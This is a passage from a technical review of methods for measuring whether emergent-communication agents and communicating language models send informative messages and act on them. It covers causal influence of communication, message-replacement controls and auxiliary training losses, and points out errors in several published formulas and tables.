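The reported minimum is the value when changing the message has no effect on the listener's action probabilities. The published formula gives zero in that case, but the minimums in the table are ln 4, ln 6 and ln 10, the logarithms of the numbers of symbols. All three reported averages are also too high to have come from the formula, because mutual information cannot exceed the logarithm of the number of actions, which is 0.693, 1.386 and 2.079 in these games. Lowe and colleagues do not explain the difference.

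Only the excess over the minimum is therefore informative. This excess is greatest in the smallest game, although the raw averages would make messages seem to matter most in the largest. Researchers who compare their own CIC with these values need to subtract the minimum first.

Lowe and colleagues conclude that the message had no effect on the other agent's action in the vast majority of games, but "little or no effect" would be more accurate. In the smallest game, the 2% margin allows an excess of up to 0.028. If the excess behaves like mutual information, a listener that went left 62% of the time after one symbol and 38% after another, equally common symbol would fall just outside this margin. A slightly smaller shift would count as no effect.

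The other 10.7% of games might include some stronger responses. Even if they account for all of the average excess, they would average at most about 0.2 nats, roughly the value for a listener that switched from going left 80% of the time to 20%. The abstract's claim that messages do not affect the other agent "in any way" is therefore too strong for the smallest game, although the responses did not measurably raise the reward.

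Predictable speakers could also help explain the low CIC values if the researchers weighted messages as their algorithm specifies. In the largest game, the entropy of the messages over all games was 0.855 nats, and knowing the speaker's next action reduced it by 0.541 nats. Knowing the whole payoff table should reduce it by at least as much, which leaves at most about 0.31 nats of entropy within a single game. CIC could not have exceeded this, however attentive the listener was. Repeating the calculation with equal weights would show whether the listeners ignored all messages or only the few alternatives that their partners were likely to send. Scrambling the messages also left rewards unchanged, which is separate evidence that the messages had little effect.

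### Delayed effects, long messages and several agents

One-step CIC was adequate for the matrix games because each agent acts once, immediately after the messages. In longer games, a listener may hear where a treasure is but not use that information until it reaches a fork ten steps later. Changing the message would not alter its next step, so one-step CIC would be zero.

Eccles and colleagues extended CIC to cover delayed effects. Let x be everything the listener has observed, done and heard so far, and x′ the same history without the messages. Their measure is:

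CIC(x) = D( π(a | x) ‖ π̄(a | x′) )

This captures the combined effect of all past messages on one action. To estimate π̄, they run the listener's network a second time with zeros in place of the messages, and train this second output to predict the listener's policy when it receives the messages. If training succeeds, π̄ is the listener's average policy over the messages it might have received given x′. A listener that reacts the same way to every message therefore scores zero, which it might not if the messages were simply deleted. If training fails, the error in π̄ adds to the divergence and makes the listener seem more responsive than it is.

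CIC can still miss influence that has already shaped the listener's behaviour. Suppose the message sends the listener into the left tunnel, where the only sensible action is to keep walking. The history x′ now includes the turn, so the message makes no difference to the next step. CIC is high at the fork and close to zero afterwards, although the listener is in the tunnel only because of the message. To capture the whole effect, an experimenter could change the message at the beginning and rerun the rest of the episode.

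Averages over time can hide brief but important effects. If a message determines the listener's action on one step in ten and has no effect on the others, average CIC is only 0.07 nats, even with two equally weighted messages. Reporting how CIC is distributed over time helps reveal these effects.

Messages of several symbols cause two further problems. If a speaker sends the symbols one at a time, the listener may wait for the last one before it acts. Jaques and colleagues note that measures limited to two consecutive time steps cannot detect this kind of influence. If the speaker sends the whole string at once, there may be too many messages to test. With strings of three symbols from an alphabet of ten, there are 1,000 possible messages to test for every listener in every situation.

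Lowe and colleagues suggest testing a small sample of messages from the speaker's policy and tracking their effects for a limited time, only on agents near the speaker, but they leave the details to future work. If the speaker is predictable, the sample would be nearly useless because it would mostly contain copies of the same message. The sample size also caps the measured mutual information, which can't exceed ln 10 for ten equally weighted messages, even if the listener responds differently to each of 1,000 possible messages.

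With several speakers, changing one message at a time may fail to show that the messages matter. If two scouts both report an enemy and the listener retreats when it receives at least one such report, changing either report alone doesn't change what the listener does. Each scout's CIC can therefore be zero even though the reports jointly caused the retreat. An experimenter would have to change both reports to detect their effect.

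When a speaker has several listeners, a summed measure of influence is ambiguous. Jaques and colleagues add up a speaker's influence over all the other agents, so a total of 0.6 nats might mean that one agent responded strongly or that four responded weakly. Reporting the influence for each speaker-listener pair avoids this.

### Responses without useful content

A listener with a high CIC responds to differences between messages, but the messages need not be about anything. In the coin-betting game, a listener that bets according to randomly chosen symbols wins only half its bets, yet its CIC is 0.69 nats, even when each message is weighted by the speaker's probability of sending it. Lowe and colleagues accordingly consider CIC neither sufficient nor necessary for positive signalling.

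Eccles and colleagues point out that most ways of making a listener's actions depend on messages are actively unhelpful, particularly before the speaker has developed a good code. Greater influence on the listener therefore doesn't necessarily mean better communication.

Lowe and colleagues recommend intervening on both the environment and the message to connect the listener's response with the message's content. In the coin game, an experimenter could turn the coin over and check whether the speaker's message changes, then change the message and check whether the bet changes. If both effects occur and the bets are right more often than chance, the message carries information about the coin to the listener.

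### Message input norm

Running a network with many different messages can take a lot of computation, so researchers may prefer to inspect its weights instead. Each input to the first layer has its own weights, and the message input norm is the overall size of the weights attached to the message inputs. If this norm is zero and messages can enter the network only through the first layer, they cannot affect what the agent does.

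A message-weight norm above zero is only weak evidence that messages affect an agent's actions. Lowe and colleagues found that the message weights in their matrix-game agents were about as large as the payoff weights, although the messages had little effect on what the agents did. Networks start with random weights, and ordinary training doesn't usually reduce unneeded ones to exactly zero. Later layers can also discard or cancel the first layer's output.

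The norm also does not show whether the network can distinguish one message from another. Each symbol in these games has its own input, which is 1 if the agent receives that symbol and 0 otherwise. If all the symbols had identical weights, the norm could be large even though the network would treat every message alike. The differences between the symbols' weights would be a slightly better indicator.

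Cowen-Rivers and Naradowsky (2020), in *Emergent Communication with World Models*, used both message weights and CIC to check whether the listener was listening. In their grid world, a speaker sees the whole map and a listener sees only the squares around it. A flag lies at the end of one of two corridors, and the listener has time to explore only one. The listener uses the message to predict what it will observe later, and chooses its actions partly based on that prediction.

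As the agents' success rate rose above 50%, the first-layer message weights became more spread out. The researchers took this as a sign that the listener had become more sensitive to messages. The timing makes the change in weights stronger evidence than a norm measured once, but the success rate alone is more convincing, because a listener that cannot see the flag can't reliably choose the right corridor more than half of the time without using the messages.

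They also plotted CIC during training and interpreted a value of 1.0 as extreme sensitivity. But 1 has no special meaning on this scale. With enough messages, the maximum is ln 2 (0.69 nats) for a listener with two actions and ln 4 (1.39 nats) for one with four. A CIC value is much easier to interpret if researchers also report the maximum for their game.

### Degrees of listening

CIC combines the number of messages that matter and the strength of each response into a single score. Cope and Schoots (2021), in *Learning to Communicate with Strangers via Channel Randomisation Methods*, define degrees of listening that depend only on how many messages matter. Under their simplest definition, the listener must choose a different action after a message than after silence. A listener has sensitivity s if its action after the message it received differs from its action after at least s other messages.

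Suppose a listener has four symbols and two actions.

| Listener | Sensitivity after A | Sensitivity after B | CIC with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goes left on every symbol | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Goes left on A, and right on B, C and D | 3 | 1 | 0.56 nats |
| Goes left on A and B, and right on C and D | 2 | 2 | 0.69 nats |

The second listener has the highest sensitivity after receiving A, but like the third, it distinguishes only two groups of messages. Sensitivity measures how many alternative messages would have changed the action, not whether the listener responds differently to each of them. It also depends on which message the listener received, so a fair summary would average over messages and situations.

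If the policy gives probabilities instead of a single action, almost any change in those probabilities counts as a response. A listener whose probability of going left changes from 0.50 to 0.51 would be rated as sensitive as one that reverses its decision. Researchers could set a minimum size for the change or report sensitivity alongside CIC.

Cope and Schoots say that an agent is "sensitively listening" if its sensitivity equals the number of possible observations or the number of messages, whichever is smaller. No agent can meet this standard as written when there are at least as many observations as messages, because the action after a message cannot differ from itself. With four messages, for example, the highest possible sensitivity is 3. Subtracting one from the number of messages corrects this. They call a code rich if the speaker can signal many different things and the listener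 is highly sensitive. This definition is useful because it requires evidence about both agents.

### Does CIC detect only obedience?

Cowen-Rivers and Naradowsky object that an immediate change in behaviour is a poor model of listening. They observe that people take in a lot of information every day but seldom change what they are doing because of it. A good listener might use a message much later or ignore it completely. The two researchers argue that training agents to respond immediately can turn messages into commands. They want a listener to treat a report about a distant object as if it had seen the object itself.

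Their own task cannot show whether the listener treats a message as a command or a report. A listener would enter the left corridor whether the message meant "go left" or "the flag is in the left corridor", and Cowen-Rivers and Naradowsky acknowledge that the distinction does not matter there. An experimenter could test for it by starting the listener at the far end of the map, where going left would lead away from the flag. A listener that followed commands would still go left, while one that understood the report would go right.

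Peters (2025), in *Humanlike Emergent Language in Multi-Agent Systems*, objects that CIC measures only a correlation between messages and actions, and so highlights agents that follow orders. Peters argues that CIC does not capture an agent's ability to assess, reject or reinterpret a message according to its context.

Part of this objection seems mistaken. CIC measures the effect of changing the message, not a correlation in a log, and it compares responses separately in each situation. The listener that makes the best reply to a truthful announcement does not obey the speaker, since its response to "left" depends on the payoffs. CIC with equal weights still detects that it is listening.

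The objection is stronger for messages that the listener rejects. If a listener reads a report, finds it implausible and carries on, its CIC is zero in that situation, just as if it had never read the report. Comparing situations can help if the listener rejects only some messages. For example, a listener that follows a reliable speaker and ignores an unreliable one will have a high CIC with the first and a low CIC with the second. This difference would show that the listener is selective, but averaging over both speakers would hide it.

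Peters plans to develop agents that evaluate messages before responding, and a new measure of whether an agent actively processes communication. The paper outlines a doctoral project and doesn't yet define the measure. If a listener rejects every message, its actions won't reveal any processing, so the measure would probably have to examine the network's internal state. It would then need to avoid the weakness of the message input norm, because almost any message changes some internal values in the network that receives it.

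## Replacing messages in trained systems and watching the result

CIC measures how changing a message alters the listener's action probabilities. Researchers can also let the game continue with the changed message and measure how well the agents do. The score then includes delayed effects and shows whether the listener's response helped. But the score can stay the same even when the listener responds to the message, because some responses don't affect success.

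In these tests, researchers change the messages only after training, so unlike agents trained with scrambled messages, the listeners have not learned to ignore them.

### Why silence is a poor control

A lower score after switching off the channel does not prove that the messages carried information. Lowe and colleagues warn that a trained listener may fail simply because silence is unfamiliar to it.

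Suppose a speaker always sends A, whatever it sees. The listener sees a number x, which is equally likely to be 1 or −1, and should go left if x is positive and right if it is negative. Its trained network calculates:

s = x + 3a − 3

Here a is 1 if A arrives and 0 otherwise, and the listener goes left if s is above zero. During training a is always 1, so s equals x and the listener is always right. If an experimenter replaces the messages with zeros, s becomes −2 or −4. The listener then always goes right, and its success rate falls from 100% to 50%, although its partner's messages carried no information.

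Training doesn't discourage these weights, because a message that never changes acts as a constant in the formula. Experimenters can avoid this failure by replacing every message with one familiar symbol, as Eccles and colleagues did in the game Treasure Hunt. In the example, that symbol would be A, and the score would stay at 100%.

Some agents can choose to stay silent during training, so silence is familiar to their listeners, but it may also carry information. If a lookout speaks only when it sees an enemy, switching off its channel amounts to reporting that there is no enemy.

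### A ladder of replacements

A better approach is to compare several replacements that keep more and more of the real message's properties.

| Comparison | What it isolates |
|---|---|
| Zeros or no message, against noise with the usual statistics | The presence of normal-looking input |
| Noise, against a real message from another case | The typical form of a message |
| A message from another case, against the current message | Content specific to this case |
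| The listener's own message, against the speaker's message | The contribution of another agent |

For discrete messages, noise that matches the speaker's usual statistics consists of random symbols, each drawn as often as the speaker uses it. If each message is a single symbol, this is much the same as using a message from another game. The two methods differ for strings and vectors, because random symbols can form strings the speaker would never send, while a message from another game has a normal structure.

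Testing the listener with its own message matters when producing a message takes a lot of computation. The listener might do better with a message only because of the extra work done on the problem, which it could have done itself.

In *Entropy Minimization In Emergent Languages*, Kharitonov, Chaabouni and colleagues (2019) tested whether the listener used the speaker's messages by replacing them with borrowed ones. The speaker saw an eight-bit number and sent one of 1,024 symbols. The listener saw some of the bits and had to name the whole number. In successful pairs, the entropy of the messages stayed close to the number of bits the listener was missing, so the speaker sent little more than the listener needed.

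The exception was the game in which the listener saw all eight bits. The messages should have carried almost no information in this game, but they carried considerably more. The researchers shuffled the messages across all the numbers and gave them to the listener, leaving its own input unchanged. Its performance did not suffer, so it was ignoring the messages.

This is another case of signalling without listening. Shared hidden layers cannot explain it, because this speaker had no actions to choose and shared no parameters with the listener. More likely, it happened because the researchers always took the speaker's most probable symbol when they tested it. Such a speaker conveys information unless it uses the same symbol for every number, and nothing in this setup encouraged that.

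Replacing messages one speaker at a time can also show how much each speaker matters. In *Learning to cooperate*, a navigation study from 2020, five speakers sent messages to one listener. Replacing a single speaker's message with a random one from that speaker's vocabulary lowered performance by between 28% and 88%, depending on the speaker. Five drops of at least 28% add up to at least 140%, so they cannot be separate shares of the team's success. The listener probably had to combine several messages, so one false message made the others less useful. The two scouts who report the same enemy are the opposite case, because changing one report has no effect.

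### What a message from another case does to the listener

A message borrowed from another case has a normal form but is usually wrong for the current one, so a listener that relies on it may do worse than one that receives no message.

Suppose a listener sees a coin through fog and can guess which side is up 80% of the time. The speaker is occasionally silent, and the listener is used to this. When the speaker sends a message, the message is always correct and the listener follows it.

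| What the listener receives | Correct guesses |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 80% |
| A message from another game | 50% |
| The current message | 100% |

The channel improves the score by 20 percentage points compared with silence. Giving the listener somebody else's message lowers the score to 30 points below silence, so replacing that message with the right one raises it by 50 points. This 50-point gain overstates what the content is worth compared with silence, because 30 of those points only reverse a loss that the experimenter caused by swapping the messages and that doesn't occur when the listener uses the channel normally.

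### Two-way messages in Pong and Collectors

In *Bidirectional Emergent Language in Situated Environments*, Wolff, Mayer and colleagues (2024) applied noise more selectively. They trained pairs of agents on two games in which the agents could not see each other. In Multi-Agent Pong, the pair must keep two balls from getting past them. In Collectors, the agents move around a plane and must reach each target before its countdown ends. An agent earns 1 point for each catch or target, and a miss costs both agents a point and ends the game.

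Agents can do moderately well without messages, since each can often deal with whatever is closest. In Pong, pairs trained without a channel reached a reward of about 25, while pairs with one reached more than 100. In Collectors, a channel raised the reward from about 10 to as much as 40. Longer messages did not help in Pong and slowed learning in Collectors.

To find out when the listener used the messages, the researchers replaced each message with every possible alternative and recorded the largest Kullback-Leibler divergence between the listener's original and new policies. This measure is similar to CIC but takes the maximum effect instead of the average. They called a time step sensitive if the divergence exceeded 0.02. This is a low threshold, since a listener with two options exceeds it when the probability of choosing one shifts from 50% to 60%.

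They then replaced the agents' messages with noise at only the sensitive steps, only the other steps, or all steps. The table gives the average game length, and longer is better.

| Game and message length | Real messages | Noise at other steps | Noise at sensitive steps | Noise at all steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong, 1 symbol | 844.0 | 803.1 | 443.9 | 460.4 |
| Pong, 3 symbols | 876.3 | 845.9 | 379.3 | 436.7 |
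| Collectors, 1 symbol | 231.1 | 256.4 | 47.0 | 47.0 |
| Collectors, 4 symbols | 99.4 | 84.9 | 83.4 | 76.2 |

For the one-symbol Collectors agents, the paper's text gives 272.7 and 38.2 where the table has 231.1 and 47.0, but the fall is large either way. In the first three rows, noise at the sensitive steps did about as much damage as noise at every step, and noise at the other steps did very little.

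Noise can be expected to change the listener's actions at steps chosen for their sensitivity, but the changed actions are not necessarily worse. In the shorter games, the listener acted better on real messages than on random ones, which measuring divergence alone could not have shown. The test works less well with four symbols, where noise at the sensitive steps did barely more damage than noise at the others.

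According to Wolff and colleagues, when noise replaced their messages, the one-symbol Collectors agents had shorter games than agents with no channel. The drop in game length therefore reflects both the loss of useful messages and the harm from believing false ones, or from never having learned to play without messages.

#### Saliency maps

Running these tests throughout training would take a lot of computation, so the researchers tracked saliency instead. The saliency of an input is the size of the gradient of the network's output with respect to that input:

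S = | ∂F / ∂x |

They rescaled the values at each step to lie between 0 and 1 and called a message important if at least one of its inputs scored above 0.8. The share of steps with important messages rose as the agents' performance improved.

The pattern was less clear for longer messages. With more inputs, one of them is more likely to score highly by chance, even in an untrained network. The rescaling also makes the measure relative, so a message's score can rise because the listener has stopped attending to something else. A gradient describes the effect of a tiny change, but a symbol is either present or absent. Wolff and colleagues recommend saliency mainly for exploration.

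#### Diagnostic classifiers

The researchers also tested two guesses about what the messages meant. In Pong, they trained a classifier to determine from both agents' messages which agent was higher up. In Collectors, the classifier was trained to predict which target each agent would be heading for five steps later. A second classifier received one agent's full observation, including the message that agent had received.

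| Game | Accuracy from messages alone | Accuracy from one agent's full observation |
|---|---|---|
| Pong | 68–72% | 88–93% |
| Collectors | 66–79% | 93–96% |

If each agent is higher about half the time, the Pong messages clearly carry some information about position. The second column is harder to interpret, because an agent close to one ball can guess that its partner is near the other. Wolff and colleagues consider this unlikely to explain the result, since they used only sensitive steps, where an agent's own view should be ambiguous. A third classifier, given the observation without the message, would have shown whether such guessing explains the result.

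They conclude that the agents send meaningful messages and act on them only when they cannot succeed without coordinating. The noise test supports the claim about when agents act on messages. But the classifiers were given no messages from steps where the agents could succeed without coordinating, so the speakers may have been just as informative at those steps, as Kharitonov and colleagues' speaker was when its messages weren't needed.

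### Language models that exchange internal vectors

Zhang and Emu used more of the ladder when they audited language models that exchange vectors instead of text. Developers hope that vectors preserve information that a model would lose by choosing particular words. But scores could also improve with vectors because of the extra computation, or simply because the model receives more input.

In the tested method, LatentMAS, the speaker works on a question without writing anything down. It then passes the listener its key-value cache, the vectors that a language model stores as it processes text. The listener adds these vectors to its own and writes the final answer.

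The two researchers ran the method with two Qwen3 models, which have about 4 billion and 8 billion parameters. The tasks were GSM8K (arithmetic word problems), ARC-Challenge (multiple-choice science questions) and MATH-500 (competition mathematics). The listener answered each question with no message, with the speaker's message about that question, with a message about another question from the same test, and with a message it had produced itself using a matched amount of computation. For the message about another question, they averaged results over four messages of similar length. They kept the listener's prompt and settings the same throughout and used artificial noise only as a diagnostic.

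The overall effect of the channel is the difference in accuracy between the current message and no message. It splits exactly into two parts:

current − none = (other − none) + (current − other)

Zhang and Emu call the last part the content-attributable gain. The table gives all three differences in percentage points.

| Task | Model | Questions | Overall effect | Effect of another question's message | Content-attributable gain |
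|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 4B | 100 | −1.00 | −6.17 | +5.17 |
| GSM8K | 8B | 60 | +1.67 | +3.96 | −2.29 |
| ARC-Challenge | 4B | 80 | −0.63 | −2.97 | +2.34 |
| ARC-Challenge | 8B | 40 | 0.00 | −1.56 | +1.56 |
| MATH-500 | 4B | 60 | +15.00 | +8.33 | +6.67 |
| MATH-500 | 8B | 40 | +10.00 | +8.13 | +1.88 |

On GSM8K, the channel hardly changed either model's overall accuracy. For the smaller model, a message about the wrong question lowered accuracy by about 6 points, and the right message recovered most of that loss. The 95% confidence intervals for both effects excluded zero. The larger model's estimates had the opposite signs.

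Zhang and Emu describe the near-zero result as two opposing effects of communication. This is possible if any message of this kind distracts the listener, whatever it is about. The real message would then both distract and inform, and the two effects would nearly cancel. But the listener may instead have believed a message about the wrong question, as the coin in the fog suggests, in which case the 6-point loss never occurs in normal use. Both explanations predict the same three scores. Either way, the smaller model was responding to content, which overall accuracy would not have revealed.

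The MATH-500 results are odder, because a message about a different problem improved accuracy by about 8 points. The message may have served as a worked example, or it may have changed how the listener wrote its answer. The researchers capped each answer at 2,048 tokens (pieces of words) and gave no credit if they could not find a final answer in the output, so any message that made the listener finish sooner could have raised accuracy. They also define a comparison with messages from a different benchmark, which would help narrow down the explanations.

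#### Does it take another agent?

Zhang and Emu call the difference between the speaker's message and the listener's own the self-substitution gap. On GSM8K, it was −2.00 points for the smaller model. On MATH-500, it was +6.67 for the smaller model and +10.00 for the larger one. Only the +10.00 gap had an interval that excluded zero (2.50 to 20.00).

Subtracting each gap from the overall effect shows how the listener's own message compares with no message.

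| Task and model | Another question's message | Listener's own message | Speaker's message |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, 4B | −6.17 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| MATH-500, 4B | +8.33 | +8.33 | +15.00 |
| MATH-500, 8B | +8.13 | 0.00 | +10.00 |

Zhang and Emu take the last row as a sign that a separate agent can add value even when content specific to the question adds little. But most of that value appeared even when the messages were about other problems, so the speaker probably contributed little insight into the problem being solved. Strangely, the listener's own work on the right problem helped less than the speaker's work on the wrong one.

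Chance may partly explain these results, so the method of comparison is more persuasive than the individual numbers. With 40 questions, a difference of 10 points is four answers, and the MATH-500 results come from one run per model. The researchers treated effects within 1 point of zero as negligible, but none of the intervals for the content gains and self-substitution gaps on GSM8K and MATH-500 was narrow enough to fit inside that range, so the results do not establish that any of these effects is absent.

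The audit also compared changes in accuracy with changes in the probabilities for the first token of the answer, and the two often did not match. Some runs of the smaller model on GSM8K and ARC-Challenge showed large changes in these probabilities without any overall benefit, while accuracy on MATH-500 rose even in runs where the probabilities hardly changed. The first token of a long piece of reasoning may be a poor predictor of its conclusion, which is another case of one-step measures missing delayed effects.

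### When listening does harm

A listener may be better off ignoring a wrong message. Gong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers*, studied this with language models that communicate in ordinary text. One model drafts an answer with its reasoning. A second model receives the draft along with evidence of its own, such as relevant passages or a description of a database, and gives the final answer.

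The researchers kept the evidence the same and showed the listener the original draft, a draft rewritten to reach the opposite conclusion, or "N/A" in place of the draft. If "N/A" confused the listener, its score in that condition would fall and the drafts would look more helpful than they were, so confusion cannot explain a finding that the drafts lowered the score.

The table shows GPT-4o-mini's average scores on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several passages. Answers that share some words with the correct one earn partial credit.

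| Original draft | No message | Original message | Opposite conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong (100 questions) | 57.4 | 37.0 | 66.7 |
| Correct (100 questions) | 90.8 | 96.0 | 57.0 |

Wrong drafts lowered the listener's score by about 20 points compared with no message, and corrupting a correct draft lowered it by almost 34. The gains from corrected drafts are less informative because the corrections gave the listener extra help: they came from a different model that had been told the original answer was wrong and given the evidence.

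Rewriting also changed much of the reasoning. In a stricter test, the researchers changed only the final answer and at most one sentence that stated the conclusion. On MuSiQue, another set of multi-step questions, this overturned 12 of the 48 answers that GPT-4o-mini had got right alone and 13 of 51 for DeepSeek-V3.2, but only 3 of 49 for Kimi K2.6. On BIRD, where the models write database queries, it overturned one answer in 113 across the three models.

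Across five listeners and five benchmarks, the original messages overturned 297 of the 2,667 answers (11.1%) that the listener would have got right alone. The highest rate was 32%, for Kimi K2.6 on BIRD (24 of 75). The abstract attributes that figure to incorrect messages, but the count includes every message the listener received. Where the researchers could check, 90% of the overturned answers followed a wrong draft.

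Answers that start out correct can only get worse, so some of these changes could be ordinary variation between runs. A control on HotpotQA suggests that most are not. Gong and colleagues took 64 questions that GPT-4o-mini could answer correctly on its own but for which the draft was wrong. The model got 17 of them wrong when the prompt included the draft and one when the same prompt left it out. Describing the draft as the output of an unverified tool reduced the errors only to 16, as did telling the model to prioritize the evidence.

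The listener also gave the same wrong answer as the draft in 77 of the 82 overturned answers that the researchers examined (94%). Random confusion would rarely produce this much agreement.

Messages can make a listener's answers worse, so if removing them doesn't lower the score, the listener may still have used them. In the main HotpotQA experiment, hiding the drafts raised GPT-4o-mini's score from 67.2 to 72.9 because the model had relied on them too readily. Averaged over listeners and benchmarks, messages changed the score by only −0.6 points when the listener had its own evidence, because the answers they corrected nearly offset the ones they spoiled.

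## Losses that reward informative messages and attentive listeners

Researchers can use measures of signalling and listening to train agents as well as test them. To do this, they add an auxiliary loss, an extra term in the training objective alongside the task reward. Agents trained on task reward alone often failed to use the channel at all, so Eccles and colleagues proposed one loss that encourages the speaker to send informative messages and another that encourages the listener to respond to them.

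### Why babbling persists

In the babbling equilibrium, the speaker sends random messages and the listener ignores them. Agents can get stuck there because, in many tasks, a small improvement by one agent earns no reward and so gives the other nothing to learn from.

Suppose the coin in the betting game lands heads 70% of the time. A listener with no useful information should always bet heads, and wins 70% of its bets. Now suppose the speaker sends A for heads and B for tails, but sends the correct symbol only 60% of the time. After a B, the coin is still heads 61% of the time, so the listener should keep betting heads. The listener gains from following the symbol only if the symbol is correct more than 70% of the time.

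The speaker has no incentive to reach that level as long as the listener always bets heads. If training also includes an entropy bonus for messages, a speaker that reached 60% accuracy by chance would drift back towards 50%.

If the listener is guessing the flip of a fair coin, a symbol that is right 51% of the time is worth following. The trap is therefore most serious when the listener has a clear best action without any message, as Eccles and colleagues argue.

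Dropping the entropy bonus only partly solves the problem. The speaker would no longer be pushed towards randomness, but it would still have no incentive to develop a code, and it would try fewer symbols. Researchers still use such bonuses to encourage speakers to explore new symbols, as in *Implicit Repair with Reinforcement Learning in Emergent Communication* (2025).

Agents that are penalized for sending messages may stop sending them. *Emergent Language as an Approach to Conscious AI* (2026) penalizes agents for each symbol and gradually increases the penalty during training, so that they speak only when it is worthwhile. It also penalizes agents that never speak. This second penalty encourages agents to send symbols, but it doesn't make the symbols informative, because a speaker could avoid it by always sending the same one.

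### The positive-signalling loss

Let x be the speaker's history, meaning everything it has observed, done and heard so far. The mutual information between its message and its history is H(M) − H(M | x), so an informative speaker varies its messages overall but is fairly predictable once we know its history. The loss of Eccles and colleagues has one term for each of these properties:

L = −λ H(M) + E[ ( H(M | x) − H\* )² ]

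Training minimizes L. The first term, weighted by λ, rewards high overall message entropy. The second penalizes the speaker when H(M | x), the entropy of its message policy given history x, differs from a target, H\*. E is the average over histories.

The speaker's network outputs its message probabilities, so researchers can calculate H(M | x) exactly at every step. They estimate H(M) by averaging those probabilities over a batch of games and taking the entropy of the average. Neither calculation involves the listener or the task reward, so the loss can train the speaker even while the listener isn't responding to its messages.

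Suppose there are four messages, λ is 1 and the target is 0.69 nats, which is half the maximum of ln 4.

| Speaker | Overall entropy | Entropy given history | Mutual information | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always sends A | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.48 |
| Sends symbols at random | 1.39 | 1.39 | 0 | −0.91 |
| Informative, with entropy at the target | 1.39 | 0.69 | 0.69 | −1.39 |
| Has a separate, fixed symbol for each of four equally common situations | 1.39 | 0 | 1.39 | −0.91 |

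The speaker in the third row might have a main symbol for each of four situations, send it 81% of the time, and otherwise pick one of the other three at random. This gives the lowest possible loss.

The perfect code in the last row has twice the mutual information of the third speaker's code, but its loss is the same as for random messages because its entropy is just as far from the target in the other direction. The loss therefore encourages the speaker to be moderately informative. If the task requires a perfectly reliable code, the task reward has to outweigh this loss.

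The loss would not change a perfectly random speaker, because its entropy is at a maximum, where the slope is zero. In practice, a network with random starting weights always responds slightly differently to different inputs, and the loss amplifies these differences whether or not they are relevant to the task.

Eccles and colleagues typically set the target entropy at about half the maximum and found that the exact value made little difference. In their Treasure Hunt game, which has five symbols, they used 0.8, almost exactly half of ln 5. In a game with 20 symbols, they used 1.0, a third of ln 20.

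### Why maximizing mutual information directly worked badly

Eccles and colleagues tried training the speaker without the target, simply maximizing H(M) − H(M | x), and found that this led to poor solutions. They suggest two reasons, both related to the best policies under this objective being deterministic for any given history.

The first explanation, that the gradient of the entropy becomes infinite at a deterministic policy, seems unlikely to be enough alone. The gradient does become infinite with respect to the probabilities, but networks usually produce scores that a softmax converts into probabilities, and the gradient with respect to those scores shrinks to zero.

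The second reason is more convincing. A speaker that gradually switches from mostly sending A to mostly sending B in some situation must pass through a point where no symbol has a probability above ½, and its entropy there is at least ln 2. Policies with lower entropy therefore form separate groups, and a speaker cannot move gradually from one group to another without first becoming less predictable.

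This can trap a speaker in a poor code. For example, a speaker with two symbols for four equally common situations might send A in three of them and B in the fourth, which gives a mutual information of 0.56 nats. Switching one situation from A to B would raise this to 0.69, the maximum, but if the speaker switches gradually, the mutual information first falls to about 0.48. Gradient-based training follows the local slope, so it would push the speaker back to the worse code.

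The loss with a target removes the obstacle in this case. With two symbols, half the maximum entropy is 0.35 nats, and a speaker meets that target by sending its preferred symbol 89% of the time. Starting from the same uneven code, the loss falls steadily from −0.61 to −0.69 as the speaker makes the switch, because the overall entropy rises throughout and the squared penalty near the target is too small to cancel the gain.

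#### A discrepancy between the equation and the algorithm

The published equation and algorithm for this loss disagree. The equation multiplies the overall entropy by λ, as above, whereas the algorithm multiplies the squared term by it. The two agree if λ is 1, but Eccles and colleagues report using 3. At that value, the overall entropy has three times the weight of the squared term in the equation but a third of its weight in the algorithm, a ninefold difference.

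This doesn't change which policies minimize the loss when it is the only objective, provided that the speaker can reach maximum overall entropy and the target at the same time. It does affect how training reaches those policies and what happens when the loss conflicts with the task reward.

The algorithm also leaves out the minus sign in both entropy calculations. This is harmless for the overall entropy, because the algorithm adds the resulting negative number to the loss, which rewards high entropy as intended. But the squared term becomes (H(M | x) + H\*)², which is smallest when the speaker is completely deterministic, so the term pushes H(M | x) toward zero rather than toward H\*. The fix is to restore the minus sign only in the squared term.

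### The positive-listening loss

The listener's loss builds on Eccles and colleagues' extended version of CIC. As before, π(a | x) is the listener's policy given its full history, x. A second output of the same network, π̄(a | x′), predicts that policy from x′, the same history with the messages replaced by zeros.

Two terms then train the network. The first is a cross-entropy loss, which makes the second output a good prediction of the listener's actual policy:

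L_ce = −Σ π(a | x) ln π̄(a | x′)

The second is the positive-listening loss itself:

L_pl = −Σ |π(a | x) − π̄(a | x′)|

The sum of absolute differences is called the L1 distance. Because of the minus sign, training increases this distance, which makes the listener's behaviour harder to predict without seeing the messages. Eccles and colleagues chose the L1 distance over Kullback-Leibler divergence because training was more stable. One likely reason is that the L1 distance cannot exceed 2, while the divergence has no upper limit.

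Suppose a listener receives A and B equally often. It goes left 80% of the time after A and 40% of the time after B. The best prediction without the message is the average, 60%, and the cross-entropy loss trains the second output to match it. After A, the distance is |0.8 − 0.6| + |0.2 − 0.4| = 0.4. After B it is also 0.4, so the positive-listening loss is −0.4. A listener that ignored the messages would have a loss of 0, and one that always went left on A and right on B would have a loss of −1.

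#### Where the gradients stop

Each loss should change only one of the two outputs. The cross-entropy loss sends gradients only through the prediction, and the positive-listening loss sends them only through the listener's actual policy.

Without the second restriction, the network could increase the distance by making a bad prediction. If the second output predicted that the listener would always go right, the distance would be 1.6 after A and 0.8 after B. The average would triple from 0.4 to 1.2, although the listener responded to messages exactly as before.

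Without the first restriction, the listener could reduce the cross-entropy by making its actual behaviour easier to predict without messages. The simplest way to do that is to ignore the messages, which is what the loss is meant to discourage.

Stopping the gradients doesn't separate the two outputs completely, because they share the same network's weights. The prediction can also lag behind the listener's changing policy, which inflates the distance just as it inflates CIC.

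#### Removing all the messages

Eccles and colleagues also tested a version that removes only the latest message, but it gave no improvement. A speaker that has found treasure may send the same symbol for many steps. Removing the last copy then makes little difference to a listener that remembers the earlier ones, so the one-step version would give that listener almost no credit for acting on the message.

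### How each loss helps the other agent

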